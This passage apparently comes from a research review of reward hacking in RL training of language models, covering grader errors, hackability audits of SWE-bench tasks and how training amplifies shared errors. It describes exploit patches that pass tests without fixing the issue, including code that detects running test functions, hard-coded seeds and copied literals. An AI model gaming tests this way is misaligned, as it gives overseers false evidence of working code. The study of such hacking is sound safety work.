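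Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on a response's content, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more lenient. Their corrections held up in a stress test with this kind of noise. But Zhu and Kang found that a variant of the correction did no better than plain GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong, and both ended more than three points below clean training. Errors from wrong keys depend on the question, so they are hard to correct with one error rate for the whole pool.

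Judge models' errors are probably partly random and partly persistent. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the result of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. A persistent error would produce this pattern, but each judge had only one run and the smaller judge was also less precise.

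### The fraction of tasks that accept the same wrong response

The number of tasks an error affects is separate from whether it recurs. Let u be the fraction of tasks in the pool on which the grader accepts the same wrong response. A wrong key is a task-specific error with u = 1/N, because its answer earns reward on one of the N tasks. A shared error has a larger u, up to 1 if the response passes on every task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses the same letter for the sharing of errors between prompts, and reports that the amount of sharing determines whether training suppresses or amplifies hacking.

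Gupta and Joshi cite an example of a shared error, a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce this behavior. Here u is the share of problems with answers that large. The error is persistent, so a policy that rounds carelessly could earn reward from it for years of compute without ever memorizing a problem.

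The examples below cross the two properties.

| | Random | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| One task | a flaky test in one problem's suite | a wrong answer key, or a test suite that omits a case |
| Many tasks | a judge model whose verdicts vary between samples | a checker that accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000 |

Of the S·B·G rollouts in a run, an average of u·S·B·G can earn undeserved reward from the error. If 3% of problems have answers above 10,000, the off-by-one error can affect about 15,000 of the 512,000 rollouts in the earlier example, regardless of pool size. A wrong answer key can affect only the rollouts on its own problem.

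### Three wrong patches

Each coding task has its own test suite, so the wrong answers its tests accept should mostly be specific to that task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides cases for checking this. Each task asks for a patch (an edit to an existing program) that fixes a described issue. Rajan ran each suspicious patch alongside a reference fix, so the exploits in this audit are based on observed differences in behaviour.

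- In a set of training data, one patch skipped any item whose path contained `root[4]['b'][2]`, which is the exact path that the test checked.
- Another patch from the same data recognized the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a table written into the code.
- In Astropy, an astronomy library, a patch looked up which functions were currently running. It made the requested change only if it found the names of two test functions, so ordinary users would still have had the old behaviour.

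All three are persistent because the tests run the same inputs on every visit. In the seed case, the task involves random numbers, but the test fixes its seeds, so the table works every time. If the test drew new seeds on each run, the table would almost always fail.

All three are also task-specific as written. No other task in the pool is likely to check that path, need that table or contain those two test functions. The Astropy patch is less clearly task-specific, because checking whether a test is running could be useful on almost any coding task.

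### What a hackability rate measures

Rajan calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. Rajan's audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. Rajan gave an attacker model the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the reference fix.

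| Attacker | Tasks with any passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 49 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 31 to 33 | 28 or 29 (57.8%) | 9 to 12 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix, three runs | 22 to 28 | 14 to 18 (32.0%) | 3 to 7 (10.2%) |

The tests are the same in every row, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The first two rows suggest that most of the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% comes from the stronger model's ability to pass the tests at all. Among tasks where Sonnet 4 could get any patch past the tests, 79% were hackable (11 of 14). For Sonnet 5.5 the share was 89% (85 of 96 over the three runs).

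More attempts raise the rate too. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together hacked 35, or 71%. A policy that trains on a small pool for many epochs gets hundreds of attempts at each task. On the other hand, nobody tells it to cheat, and it doesn't see the reference fix. When Rajan withheld the fix from the attacker, 31% of its passing "exploits" simply were the reference fix, compared with 4% when it could see the fix and had instructions to avoid it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. (The attacker may also have memorized some of these fixes, since the benchmark is public.)

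The definition of "different" is also broad, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid solution. Sonnet 4's rate is 16.3% if we count only the patches that a person judged to be real hacks.

The policy exploiting the grader's errors also changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without a reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% after the model producing them became stronger. They found no direct measurement of this effect during reinforcement learning, and they treat it as a hypothesis for graders with a reference answer.

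### How often ordinary attempts get through

The hacked share, the fraction of rewarded responses that are accepted errors, is a more useful number for judging the effect on training. Rajan comes close to measuring it on the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. The data consists of 5,016 trajectories, or records of an agent's work on a task, from a set called SWE-smith. The developers kept trajectories whose patches passed the tests and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The tests therefore determined what the model learned from, but training involved no further attempts at the same tasks.

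Rajan ran 873 of these patches, one per task, beside the reference fixes:

- 60.7% behaved differently on at least one input.
- 19.4% (169 patches) behaved differently on a case that the issue describes.
- 6.9% (60 patches) were wrong fixes, in the judgement of a model that reviewed those 169.

The drop from 19.4% to 6.9% mostly comes from harmless differences such as ordering and formatting. In 15 cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. A second model, which didn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had marked wrong and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% counting only patches both models marked wrong, or 10.5% counting those marked wrong by either. No person labelled any of these cases. The sample also leaves out patches that match the reference exactly, about 7% of those Rajan could extract, so the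 hacked share would be slightly lower if they were included.

The same procedure gave 5.4% on the training data from R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, and 2.3% on a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These rates are far below 57.8%, presumably because the agents were trying to solve the tasks. Many of the wrong fixes look like ordinary incomplete work, such as a registry that loads 400 of its 589 entries. They still count as exploits because the reward doesn't depend on what the model intended.

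### Hard-coded outputs

Hard-coding an expected output is difficult to classify. The weaker attacker repeatedly did this or something close to it. One patch sets documentation text to "BAR" when the property's name is "bar", because the test uses those two strings. Others hard-code the name of a test database, return the literal value `b'memoryview'`, match the test's file names or make an exception for a single test module. Including the Astropy patch that looks for test names, passing patches copy something literal from the tests on six of the 49 tasks.

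u depends on what counts as the same response. Each literal works on one task, so u is 1/49, or about 0.02. The habit of reading the test and writing code that satisfies only that test works on at least six tasks, so u is at least 0.12. The true value may be much higher, because this count covers one weak attacker with three patches per task. Nobody has read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

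The habit also extends across projects. In R2E-Gym, the attacker's patches to both NumPy, a numerical library, and aiohttp, a web library, checked whether tests were running. Rajan's labels for R2E-Gym rely on the strategy the attacker declared for each patch, because the run stored only excerpts of the code.

A general behaviour can also have a tiny u. Any policy can ignore the issue it is given, but in the Open-SWE-Traces sample, a patch that did so could pass on only two of 384 tasks (about 0.5%). The tests for those two tasks covered only unrelated work. Estimating u requires running the behaviour against many graders, because the behaviour alone doesn't show where it will pass.

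Whether a policy learns one task's literal or the habit of copying literals probably depends on whether it can read the tests. If it can, it can copy a new literal on its first visit to a new task, without remembering anything from earlier epochs. If the tests are hidden, it has to find the right output by chance, earn the reward and store the output for later visits, as the policy trained on the wind problem did with 12.8. Repetition then matters a great deal, and the error stays task-specific.

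Reward on held-out tasks reveals memorized answers but not a habit of exploiting grader errors that many tasks share, because that habit carries over to new tasks, as the exploits in Tan's Dafny run did. Detecting it requires a check that isn't part of the policy's reward, such as comparing its patches' output with a reference fix's on inputs the tests leave out.

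## What the training update does to a rewarded mistake

A mistake that the grader accepts earns the same reward as a correct response, but the hacked share can still change during training for two reasons. Among equally rewarded responses, the update favours those that the policy already writes often, and it also changes parameters that the policy uses on every other task. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen measure both effects against an idealized form of training in which the hacked share stays fixed.

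### Training as a filter

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training objective is then the average reward minus this penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes it:

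π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r / β)

Here x is the task, y is a response, r is its reward, and ∝ means "proportional to", scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy, moving a small amount of probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so r − β·log(π/π_ref) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives the exponential formula.

Every response that passes has r = 1, so the formula multiplies all of them by the same factor. Suppose that on one task the reference policy writes an accepted error 30% of the time, the correct answer 10% of the time, and something that fails otherwise:

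| | Accepted error | Correct answer | Rejected responses | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 75% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% | 75% |

The error and the correct answer both become more than twice as common, and the odds between them stay at three to one. Training removes failing responses and leaves the mix of passing ones unchanged. Li and colleagues use this as their null model. They note that the odds also stay fixed at every step of a multiplicative update, which scales each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Under that kind of update, no number of epochs would change a task's hacked share.

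The result holds only if the correct answer passes. When the answer key is wrong, as in the wind problem, the filter removes the correct answer, 12.7, along with every other answer that fails.

The hacked share of a whole pool can rise even when no single task's share changes. For example, the policy might pass an easy task 80% of the time with a hacked share of 5%, and a hard task 10% of the time with a hacked share of 50%. The pooled hacked share is then 10%. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing either task's hacked share, the pooled share rises to 27.5%, because the hard task now supplies half of the rewarded responses. In Li and colleagues' environment, this effect alone would add 0.057 to the pooled share. They therefore calculate the share for each task and average over tasks, and their figures below use that average.

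*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives two reasons why real training may miss the filter optimum. First, some developers drop the KL penalty, arguing that it is too conservative for long reasoning. Without it, every policy that always passes scores the same, including one that repeats a single accepted error. Second, even with the penalty, a neural network may be unable to represent the optimum exactly, so the objective has to rank approximations. In the paper's example with five responses, three of which pass, one policy nearly copies the filtered mix and passes 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single response and passes 98% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the objective ranks the second policy higher.

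### Drift within one task

The mix of passing responses can shift even if the policy learns each task separately. Consider a policy with one adjustable number θ for each possible response, which a softmax (exponentiate, then rescale) turns into probabilities. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward, without a KL penalty, changes the number for response y at the rate

dθ_y/dt = (1/N) · π_y · (r_y − V)

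where N is the pool size and V is the pass rate on this task. The term r_y − V is the response's advantage before any division by the standard deviation. The factor π_y appears because the policy learns only from responses it samples, and it samples common ones more often.

For two responses that both pass, log(π1/π2) equals θ1 − θ2, so subtracting their rates gives

d/dt log(π1/π2) = (1/N) · (π1 − π2) · (1 − V)

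In the example above, the accepted error has π1 = 0.3, the correct answer has π2 = 0.1 and the pass rate is V = 0.4. The log-odds therefore move towards the error at a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 / N = 0.12/N. If the probabilities were swapped, the log-odds would move towards the correct answer at the same rate. The drift favors the more probable response, so it helps on tasks that the policy mostly solves properly and does harm on tasks that it passes more often with an accepted error.

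The effect adds up over training. Following the equations for this task, with the failing 60% treated as one response, gives:

| Pass rate | Hacked share | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 10% |
| 95% | 92% | 8% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

With the filter, the correct answer would have ended near 25%. Here it loses ground while the reward climbs from 0.40 to 0.99.

The drift weakens as the pass rate nears 1, because a passing response then scores barely above average. At V = 0.95 with the same three-to-one odds, the rate is 0.475 × 0.05 = 0.024, a fifth of the earlier 0.12, with both divided by N. The drift weakens more slowly in standard GRPO, which divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that also shrinks near V = 1. In large groups, the earlier rate becomes about 0.24 and the rate at V = 0.95 becomes about 0.11.

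The factor 1/N links this drift to repeated epochs. Pool size doesn't change the push per visit, but a larger pool means fewer visits to each task. At a fixed compute budget, the drift therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of epochs, as long as the task's pass rate stays below 1.

Sampling makes the drift harder to reverse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the equivalent result for GRPO with a finite group of rollouts. The paper studies why training narrows the range of correct solutions a model produces, but the argument also applies to accepted errors because the reward treats them exactly like correct solutions. In a group of 16, the policy in the example writes the error about 4.8 times and the correct answer 1.6 times, and each copy pushes its own response up equally. A correct answer with a probability of 1% would appear on only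 15% of visits and get no push on the others. Lochab and colleagues also trained a small softmax policy that started with equal probabilities. GRPO amplified whichever correct response came up more often by chance, until one of them had nearly all the probability.

### The pull from other tasks

A language model has no separate numbers for each task. An update that makes a response more likely on one task usually changes its probability on others, and Li and colleagues work out the consequence for a wrong response h that some tasks accept. The effect on h at task x of training on another task x′ is approximately

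κ(x, x′) · π(h | x′) · (r(x′, h) − V) / N

The coupling κ measures how much a small step that raises the probability of h on task x′ also raises it on task x. It is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The next factor is how often the policy writes h on task x′. The bracket is 1 − V if task x′ accepts h and −V if it rejects h. So a task raises the probability of h everywhere if it accepts h and lowers it everywhere if it rejects h. A task on which the policy never writes h has no effect on it.

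Suppose there are ten tasks with equal couplings of 1, a pass rate of 0.4, and a policy that writes h 10% of the time on every task. If two tasks accept h, they contribute 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the other eight contribute −8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.32. The total is −0.20, so training suppresses h even on the two tasks that reward it. If seven tasks accept h, the total is 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30 and training amplifies it. The total changes sign when u, the fraction of tasks that accept h, equals the pass rate.

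In a real policy, u is the wrong fraction to use, because a policy doesn't write the same mistake equally often everywhere. Li and colleagues replace it with an effective value:

u_eff = (κ · π(h), summed over tasks that accept h) / (κ · π(h), summed over all tasks)

Suppose again that only two of the ten tasks accept h, but the policy writes it 30% of the time on those two and 2.5% of the time on the other eight. Then u is 0.2, but u_eff is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Training amplifies the error at a pass rate of 0.4, because the policy rarely writes h on tasks whose graders would penalize it.

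The approximate threshold is therefore u_eff = V. Since V rises during training, the pull can change direction, and in this example it would turn against h once the pass rate went above 0.75. An error that every task accepts has u_eff = 1, and no task ever pushes it down. The condition doesn't include the grader's overall false-positive rate, so a grader could accept many more wrong responses per task without changing the pull on a given error.

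This threshold rests on several assumptions:

- Every task has the same pass rate.
- Learning a correct answer on one task doesn't affect the correct answers on other tasks.
- The only route between tasks is the one through the same wrong response.
- Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

The condition also omits the correct answer's own gain on its task, a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The general split into contributions from each task is exact under gradient flow and predates this work. Li and colleagues credit it partly to Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), which studies how a model's final layer shapes its updates.

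Li and colleagues checked the approximation against the exact pull at several points in training. When averaged over the tasks in each setting, the approximation had the right sign in 93% of 28 cases. For individual tasks, it had the right sign 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the simpler version with plain u, which is close to chance. The approximation typically leaves out a part about as large as the part it includes. It predicts the direction of the average effect but doesn't locate the crossing point precisely.

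### The multiplication experiment

To measure these effects exactly, Li and colleagues built a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible response. Each of the 64 tasks is to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, and a response is any of the 100 two-digit strings. For each task, the grader accepts the correct product and one particular wrong string. In one version every task has its own wrong string (u = 1/64), in another all 64 tasks share the same one (u = 1), and other versions fall in between. The grader makes the same number of errors in every version, so the versions differ only in how many tasks share a wrong string.

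The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it on example answers, including a small share of wrong strings that the grader accepts, so that it already produced these errors before reinforcement learning. At that point it gave the correct product 44.1% of the time, and its hacked share was 0.128. Each of the 400 reinforcement learning steps used all 64 tasks and all 100 responses, weighted by their probabilities, so each step was a full epoch without sampling noise.

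Li and colleagues ran ten seeds at five learning rates, then reported for each seed the smallest learning rate whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best. A developer could apply this rule without knowing which responses were correct. The hacked share fell from 0.128 to 0.025 when each error belonged to one task, and ended at 0.160 when all tasks shared the same error. Accuracy was 97.4% with the task-specific errors and 84.0% with the shared error.

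The drop to 0.025 is well established, but the rise to 0.160 is not. With the shared error, the ten seeds ended with hacked shares between 0.02 and 0.56, and the median was 0.11, below the starting value. At this learning rate, the experiment shows that sharing an error removes most of the suppression, but not that it reliably increases the hacked share.

The controls give good evidence that shared parameters cause the difference. Li and colleagues gave each task its own copy of the transformer, started all the copies from the same checkpoint, and trained each only on its own task. With shared parameters, the change in hacked share rose by 0.021 for every doubling of the number of tasks that accepted the error. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002, and the 95% interval included zero. The copies ended with 95.9% accuracy when every task accepted the same error. If nothing learned on one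 task reaches another, a grader that accepts the same wrong string on 64 tasks is no worse than one with 64 different errors.

The starting model matters as well as the grader. In the main experiment, the first round of training had taught the model each error mostly on the tasks that accepted it. When a quarter of the tasks accepted an error, 68% of the model's probability of writing it was on those tasks. Li and colleagues then trained a new starting model to write one shared error about equally often on every task, froze it, and changed only which tasks accepted the error. Training from this model suppressed the error at every u below 1, including when half the tasks accepted it. This fits a threshold that depends on u_eff, because the policy now wrote the error on many tasks that punished it.

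Pool size mattered little in this range. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 tasks, and the change in hacked share was within 0.016 of the 64-task result at the three smallest values of u and within 0.045 at u = 1. With the number of accepting tasks fixed at 16, the hacked share fell by 0.024 when those tasks were the whole pool and by 0.081 when they were a quarter of it. So if new tasks have the same flaw at the same rate, a larger pool doesn't weaken the pull between tasks as it weakens the drift within one task.

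The number of wrong strings per task, varied from one to eight, explained 12% of the variation in how far the odds moved, while the amount of sharing, varied separately over an eightfold range, explained 43%.

### Step size can reverse the direction

The size of each step decided whether training raised or lowered the hacked share. The table gives the average change from the starting model at each learning rate, with the Adam optimizer:

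| Learning rate | Error on one task | Same error on all 64 tasks | Same error on all 64 tasks, separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | +0.002 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | +0.021 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | +0.116 |
| 0.03 | +0.331 | +0.651 | +0.164 |

(In the last column, each task has its own table of response probabilities instead of its own transformer. With the shared error, the training of the shared transformer broke down at the largest learning rate.)

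At every learning rate, the hacked share ended higher when the error affected all tasks than when it affected one. Large learning rates amplified both errors, and small ones suppressed them. The middle three rows are the most worrying. With the shared error, all three runs reached a final reward of 1.000, but the change in hacked share ranged from +0.03 to +0.87, so someone watching only the reward could not have told them apart.

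Gradient flow, which approximates training with small steps, can only widen the gap between a more likely response and a less likely one within a task, so it doesn't explain the growth of one-task errors at large learning rates. Li and colleagues note that with Adam, an accepted error can overtake a correct answer that starts out more likely. Adam rescales the update for each parameter using its past gradients, so the strength with which training reinforces a response no longer has a simple relation to the response's frequency.

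Sampled GRPO gave clearer amplification. With groups of eight and the usual division by the standard deviation, the hacked share fell by 0.103 for errors on one task and rose by 0.663 for an error on every task, and the change crossed zero at u = 0.27. With plain gradient steps (no Adam), it crossed zero at u = 0.07, and an error on every task replaced all the correct answers. The crossing point therefore depends on the training setup.

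A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the filter, as the theory predicts, but this can lower accuracy. For errors on one task, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the hacked share to its starting value and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because training without the penalty had been removing those errors. The penalty helps only when the starting mix of passing responses is better than the one training would reach without it.

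### Two repairs that remove equally many errors

If it matters this much whether tasks share an error, a count of grader errors is a poor guide to which to fix. Li and colleagues tested this by training a starting model to produce two kinds of accepted error: a wrong string that all 64 tasks accept, and another wrong string specific to each task. One repair made the grader reject the shared string, and the other made it reject all the task-specific strings. Each repair removes exactly 64 combinations of task and wrong response, so an audit that counts accepted errors would rate them equally.

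At a learning rate of 0.001, removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, and removing the task-specific errors led to 90.9%. At 0.003, where training amplifies shared errors, the gap grew to 38 ± 9 points, and removing the shared error gave higher accuracy in nine of ten seeds. The grader's reward reached at least 0.973 in every case.

The 38-point gap slightly overstates the effect of sharing parameters across tasks. Policies with separate parameters for each task showed a gap of 6 points, which can only come from drift within tasks and from differences in how often the starting model wrote each kind of error. If the effect of sharing adds to these, it accounts for about 32 points at the larger learning rate. At the smaller rate it accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. The case for repairing shared errors first is therefore strong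 when training steps are large enough to amplify them, and rather weak otherwise.

### When the hacked share feeds its own growth

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, approach the problem by grouping responses instead of following one wrong string. They divide all responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assume that the grader never rejects a correct response. Let q be the hacked share over the whole pool, and let s_C, s_H and s_R be the directions in which the parameters must move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. (Each is the gradient of the log-probability of its group.) Under exact gradient flow, the hacked share grows if and only if

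(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · |s_H − s_C|² > 0

The term with q is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses, so a larger share pushes the policy more strongly towards producing more of them. The other term is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses, and negative when learning to do the task properly moves the policy away from the errors.

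The condition amounts to a threshold on q. In a small test problem with eight tasks and 48 possible responses to each, Moya and colleagues set the squared distance to 4 and the other term to −1, so the hacked share should grow only if q starts above 0.25. When q started at 0.1, both reward and correctness improved. When it started at 0.3, the hacked share grew, and correctness rose at first and then fell. When it started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout. In the run that started at 0.3, the negative term stayed near −1 while the push from the errors kept growing.

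In the special case of drift within one task, with a separate parameter for each of three responses, the condition is that the accepted error is more common than the correct answer. The rate is again 0.12 for the example above. In a model with shared parameters, the three directions depend on all the tasks at once. They also change as the policy does, so the condition may hold at one step and fail later, which means the feedback isn't guaranteed to continue.

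The policy can improve even as the hacked share grows. If the pass rate rises fast enough, correct responses can become more common while accepted errors grow faster. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls exactly when the loss from the larger hacked share exceeds the gain from the higher pass rate.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each task asks the model to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule table, but the grader checks only the last pair. The prompt also contains a hint with the right last pair and at least one wrong earlier pair, so the model can pass by copying the hint. The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and failing answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with two tasks per round and eight rollouts per task.

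On tasks that the model had not trained on, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%. Correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The changes were in the same directions for all five seeds and for the runs that started from a different mixture of fine-tuning examples.

This run shows that a shared error depends little on repeated epochs. The policy trained on at most 40 of the pool's 608 tasks, less than a tenth of an epoch, yet it copied hints on almost every held-out task. Copying a hint works on every task (u = 1), so practice on one task also trained the policy to copy on the others. The result doesn't show how quickly a policy would find such an exploit on its own, because fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy, and copied hints made up more than half of its passing answers before reinforcement learning began.

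### From two digits to long responses

Some of these results should carry over to larger models, because they follow from the form of the update and don't depend on multiplication. Any policy that shares parameters will learn something about one task from another, and any update that subtracts the average reward will push down the probability of a response that fails. The filter result holds for any policy that reaches the exact optimum. The numbers are much less likely to carry over, since the crossing point changed with the optimizer even in the toy setting.

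The multiplication experiment differs from coding tasks most in what counts as the same mistake. In the experiment, a shared error is one identical string of two digits. Two coding patches that both copy expected outputs from the tests usually share only a strategy, and the coupling between them depends on how the model represents that strategy. The coupling could be strong enough that the habit behaves like the universal error, or the model could learn each patch almost separately. The toy experiment doesn't show which is the case. Li and colleagues also planted their errors during the first round of training, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy finds an error it has never produced. A policy with 100 possible responses also has far less to search through than a language model.

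The off-by-one errors in the mathematics checker show why the difference between u and u_eff would matter. With u at 0.03, as in the earlier example, a policy that rounds carelessly on every problem would fail most of them and learn to stop. But a policy that rounds carelessly only when the numbers are large would make the mistake almost entirely on problems where the checker accepts it. Its u_eff would be close to 1, so training could amplify the habit even though the checker rejects it on 97% of the pool.

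Measuring u_eff for a real model would require its pass rates, its gradients on individual tasks, and correct labels to identify the errors. Li and colleagues propose this as the next step but report no estimates for the language-model studies they compare. Until someone measures u_eff, their explanation of why some of those studies found amplification and others found inheritance remains a hypothesis.

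## Whether errors in individual test suites grow with repeated epochs

The drift within one task grows with the number of epochs, but that result comes from equations and very small policies. For real test suites, the usual argument is simpler and leads to the same worry:

1. Test suites have gaps, so some wrong programs pass.
2. The gaps stay where they are, so the policy meets each one again in every epoch.
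3. Whenever a wrong program passes, the update makes the policy more likely to write it again.
4. Exploits of individual test suites therefore accumulate, and they are most common late in long runs.

Rajan's audit found gaps in the tests for every set of coding tasks it covered. A simple cause, according to *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), is that a verifier that runs only the visible tests can reward code that doesn't do what the task asked. These errors also persist.

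Reinforcement is less automatic, because the policy has to write the wrong program and another rollout in its group has to fail. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how the gain from a visit depends on the pass rate for hard mathematics problems. When the policy had solved a problem in one to six of eight attempts, its solve rate on the next visit was 16 to 18 points higher. The gain was only 5 and 2 points at the two extremes of the pass rate. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so it should follow roughly the same curve. Exploits of a known gap in the tests should then grow fastest at middling pass rates and level off once most attempts pass. The argument predicts a different outcome for the end of a long run.

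The conclusion also holds only if wrong programs gain faster than correct ones. If both gain at the same rate, as in the filter result, the hacked share on each task does not change.

### Training on three tests or a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the experiment Rajan had called for, training on the same tasks with and without the gaps. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, the dataset Plesner and colleagues also used. Each exercise comes with about three tests, and the EvalPlus project has generated about 105 more per exercise, called MBPP+. Programs earned reward by passing the original tests in the "leaky" runs and the extra tests instead in the "hardened" runs. The exercises, seeds, settings and compute were the same in both.

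Zhang trained three small models this way: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. The training used five seeds per condition for each model, 400 steps of GRPO, eight rollouts per task and no KL penalty. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, and labeled every later analysis exploratory.

A rollout from the leaky run counted as an accepted error if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang also estimated where these errors would appear before any training, by having the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times. An exercise's "leakiness" was the share of attempts passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. For Qwen, this audit flagged 77 of the 250 exercises and left the other 173 as clean.

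The number of epochs follows from Zhang's totals. The five leaky Qwen runs produced 2,821 accepted errors, or 8.82% of all rollouts. (Zhang once calls this a share of rewarded rollouts, but only the share of all rollouts fits the other figures.) That makes about 32,000 rollouts over 2,000 steps, or 16 per step, from two tasks with eight rollouts each. A 400-step run therefore made 800 visits to 250 tasks, which is 3.2 epochs, or about 26 rollouts per task.

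### The hacked share stayed flat

In the Qwen runs, accepted errors made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The interval around the trend includes zero. In the audit, the untrained model's share was 15.3%, about the same as at the end of training.

The errors also appeared where the audit had predicted. They made up 45.9% of rewarded rollouts on the flagged exercises and 2.1% on the clean ones. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between leakiness before training and the hacked share during training was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. Repairing the test suites of 18 exercises would remove about half of the accepted errors.

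The training rollouts revealed accepted errors on 74 exercises where the audit had missed them, because 16 attempts had been too few to find them. Counting these errors left the total almost unchanged. The policy reached these gaps in the tests occasionally and didn't come to rely on them.

The other two models gave similar results:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | deepseek-coder-1.3b | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
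| Correlation with the audit made before training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Hacked share on flagged exercises minus clean ones | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Trend in the hacked share over 400 steps | flat | slight fall | flat |
| Groups in which every pass was an accepted error | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The last row counts only groups with at least one pass. In those groups, all the positive advantage went to accepted errors, so training did reinforce them, sometimes exclusively. On the exercises where the audit found only accepted errors among the passes, 77% of groups contained both passes and failures and so produced a real update. Only 15% of those mixed groups included a correct solution that could have competed for the reward, yet the hacked share stayed flat.

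### Effect on held-out tasks

Zhang tested the trained Qwen models on 292 unseen exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar benchmark, and scored all of them with extra tests. The hardened runs finished 0.20 points ahead of the leaky ones. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Over the same steps, the leaky runs collected 8.37 points more training reward because their tests were weaker.

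The upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is more than a third of the total gain from training. Held-out pass rates rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about two points overall.

Zhang also looked separately at the 47 held-out MBPP exercises whose original tests were leaky. On these, the leaky Qwen runs were 1.60 points behind, but five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference. For deepseek-coder, the leaky runs were 1.39 points ahead. Zhang treats this as an association that doesn't replicate, which seems right.

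### How many of the errors were real

This experiment counts an accepted error when two test suites disagree, but the extra tests can be wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases from the Qwen runs against written rules and confirmed 47.6% as wrong code, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The estimate fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6% as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The confirmed share was 45.4% for deepseek-coder and 62.8% for Llama, whose cases Zhang audited least.

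One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. EvalPlus generated the expected outputs for its extra tests from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected output for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1. On another exercise, the extra tests pass decimal numbers to a function that should receive only integers. On a third, correct but slow programs time out on very large inputs.

The real hacked share in the Qwen runs is therefore closer to 7% than 15%. Pooling real and false cases could have hidden growth in the real ones, so Zhang re-estimated the trend using only code confirmed to be wrong. The trend was still flat in all three models, and the intervals were consistent with a rise of at most about one percentage point over the run.

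The faults also weaken the comparison between conditions. The hardened runs sometimes penalized correct code, which probably reduced learning, and the held-out scores come from the same kind of extra tests. A hardened suite with fewer faults might have produced a larger gap.

### Selection of mistakes the models already made

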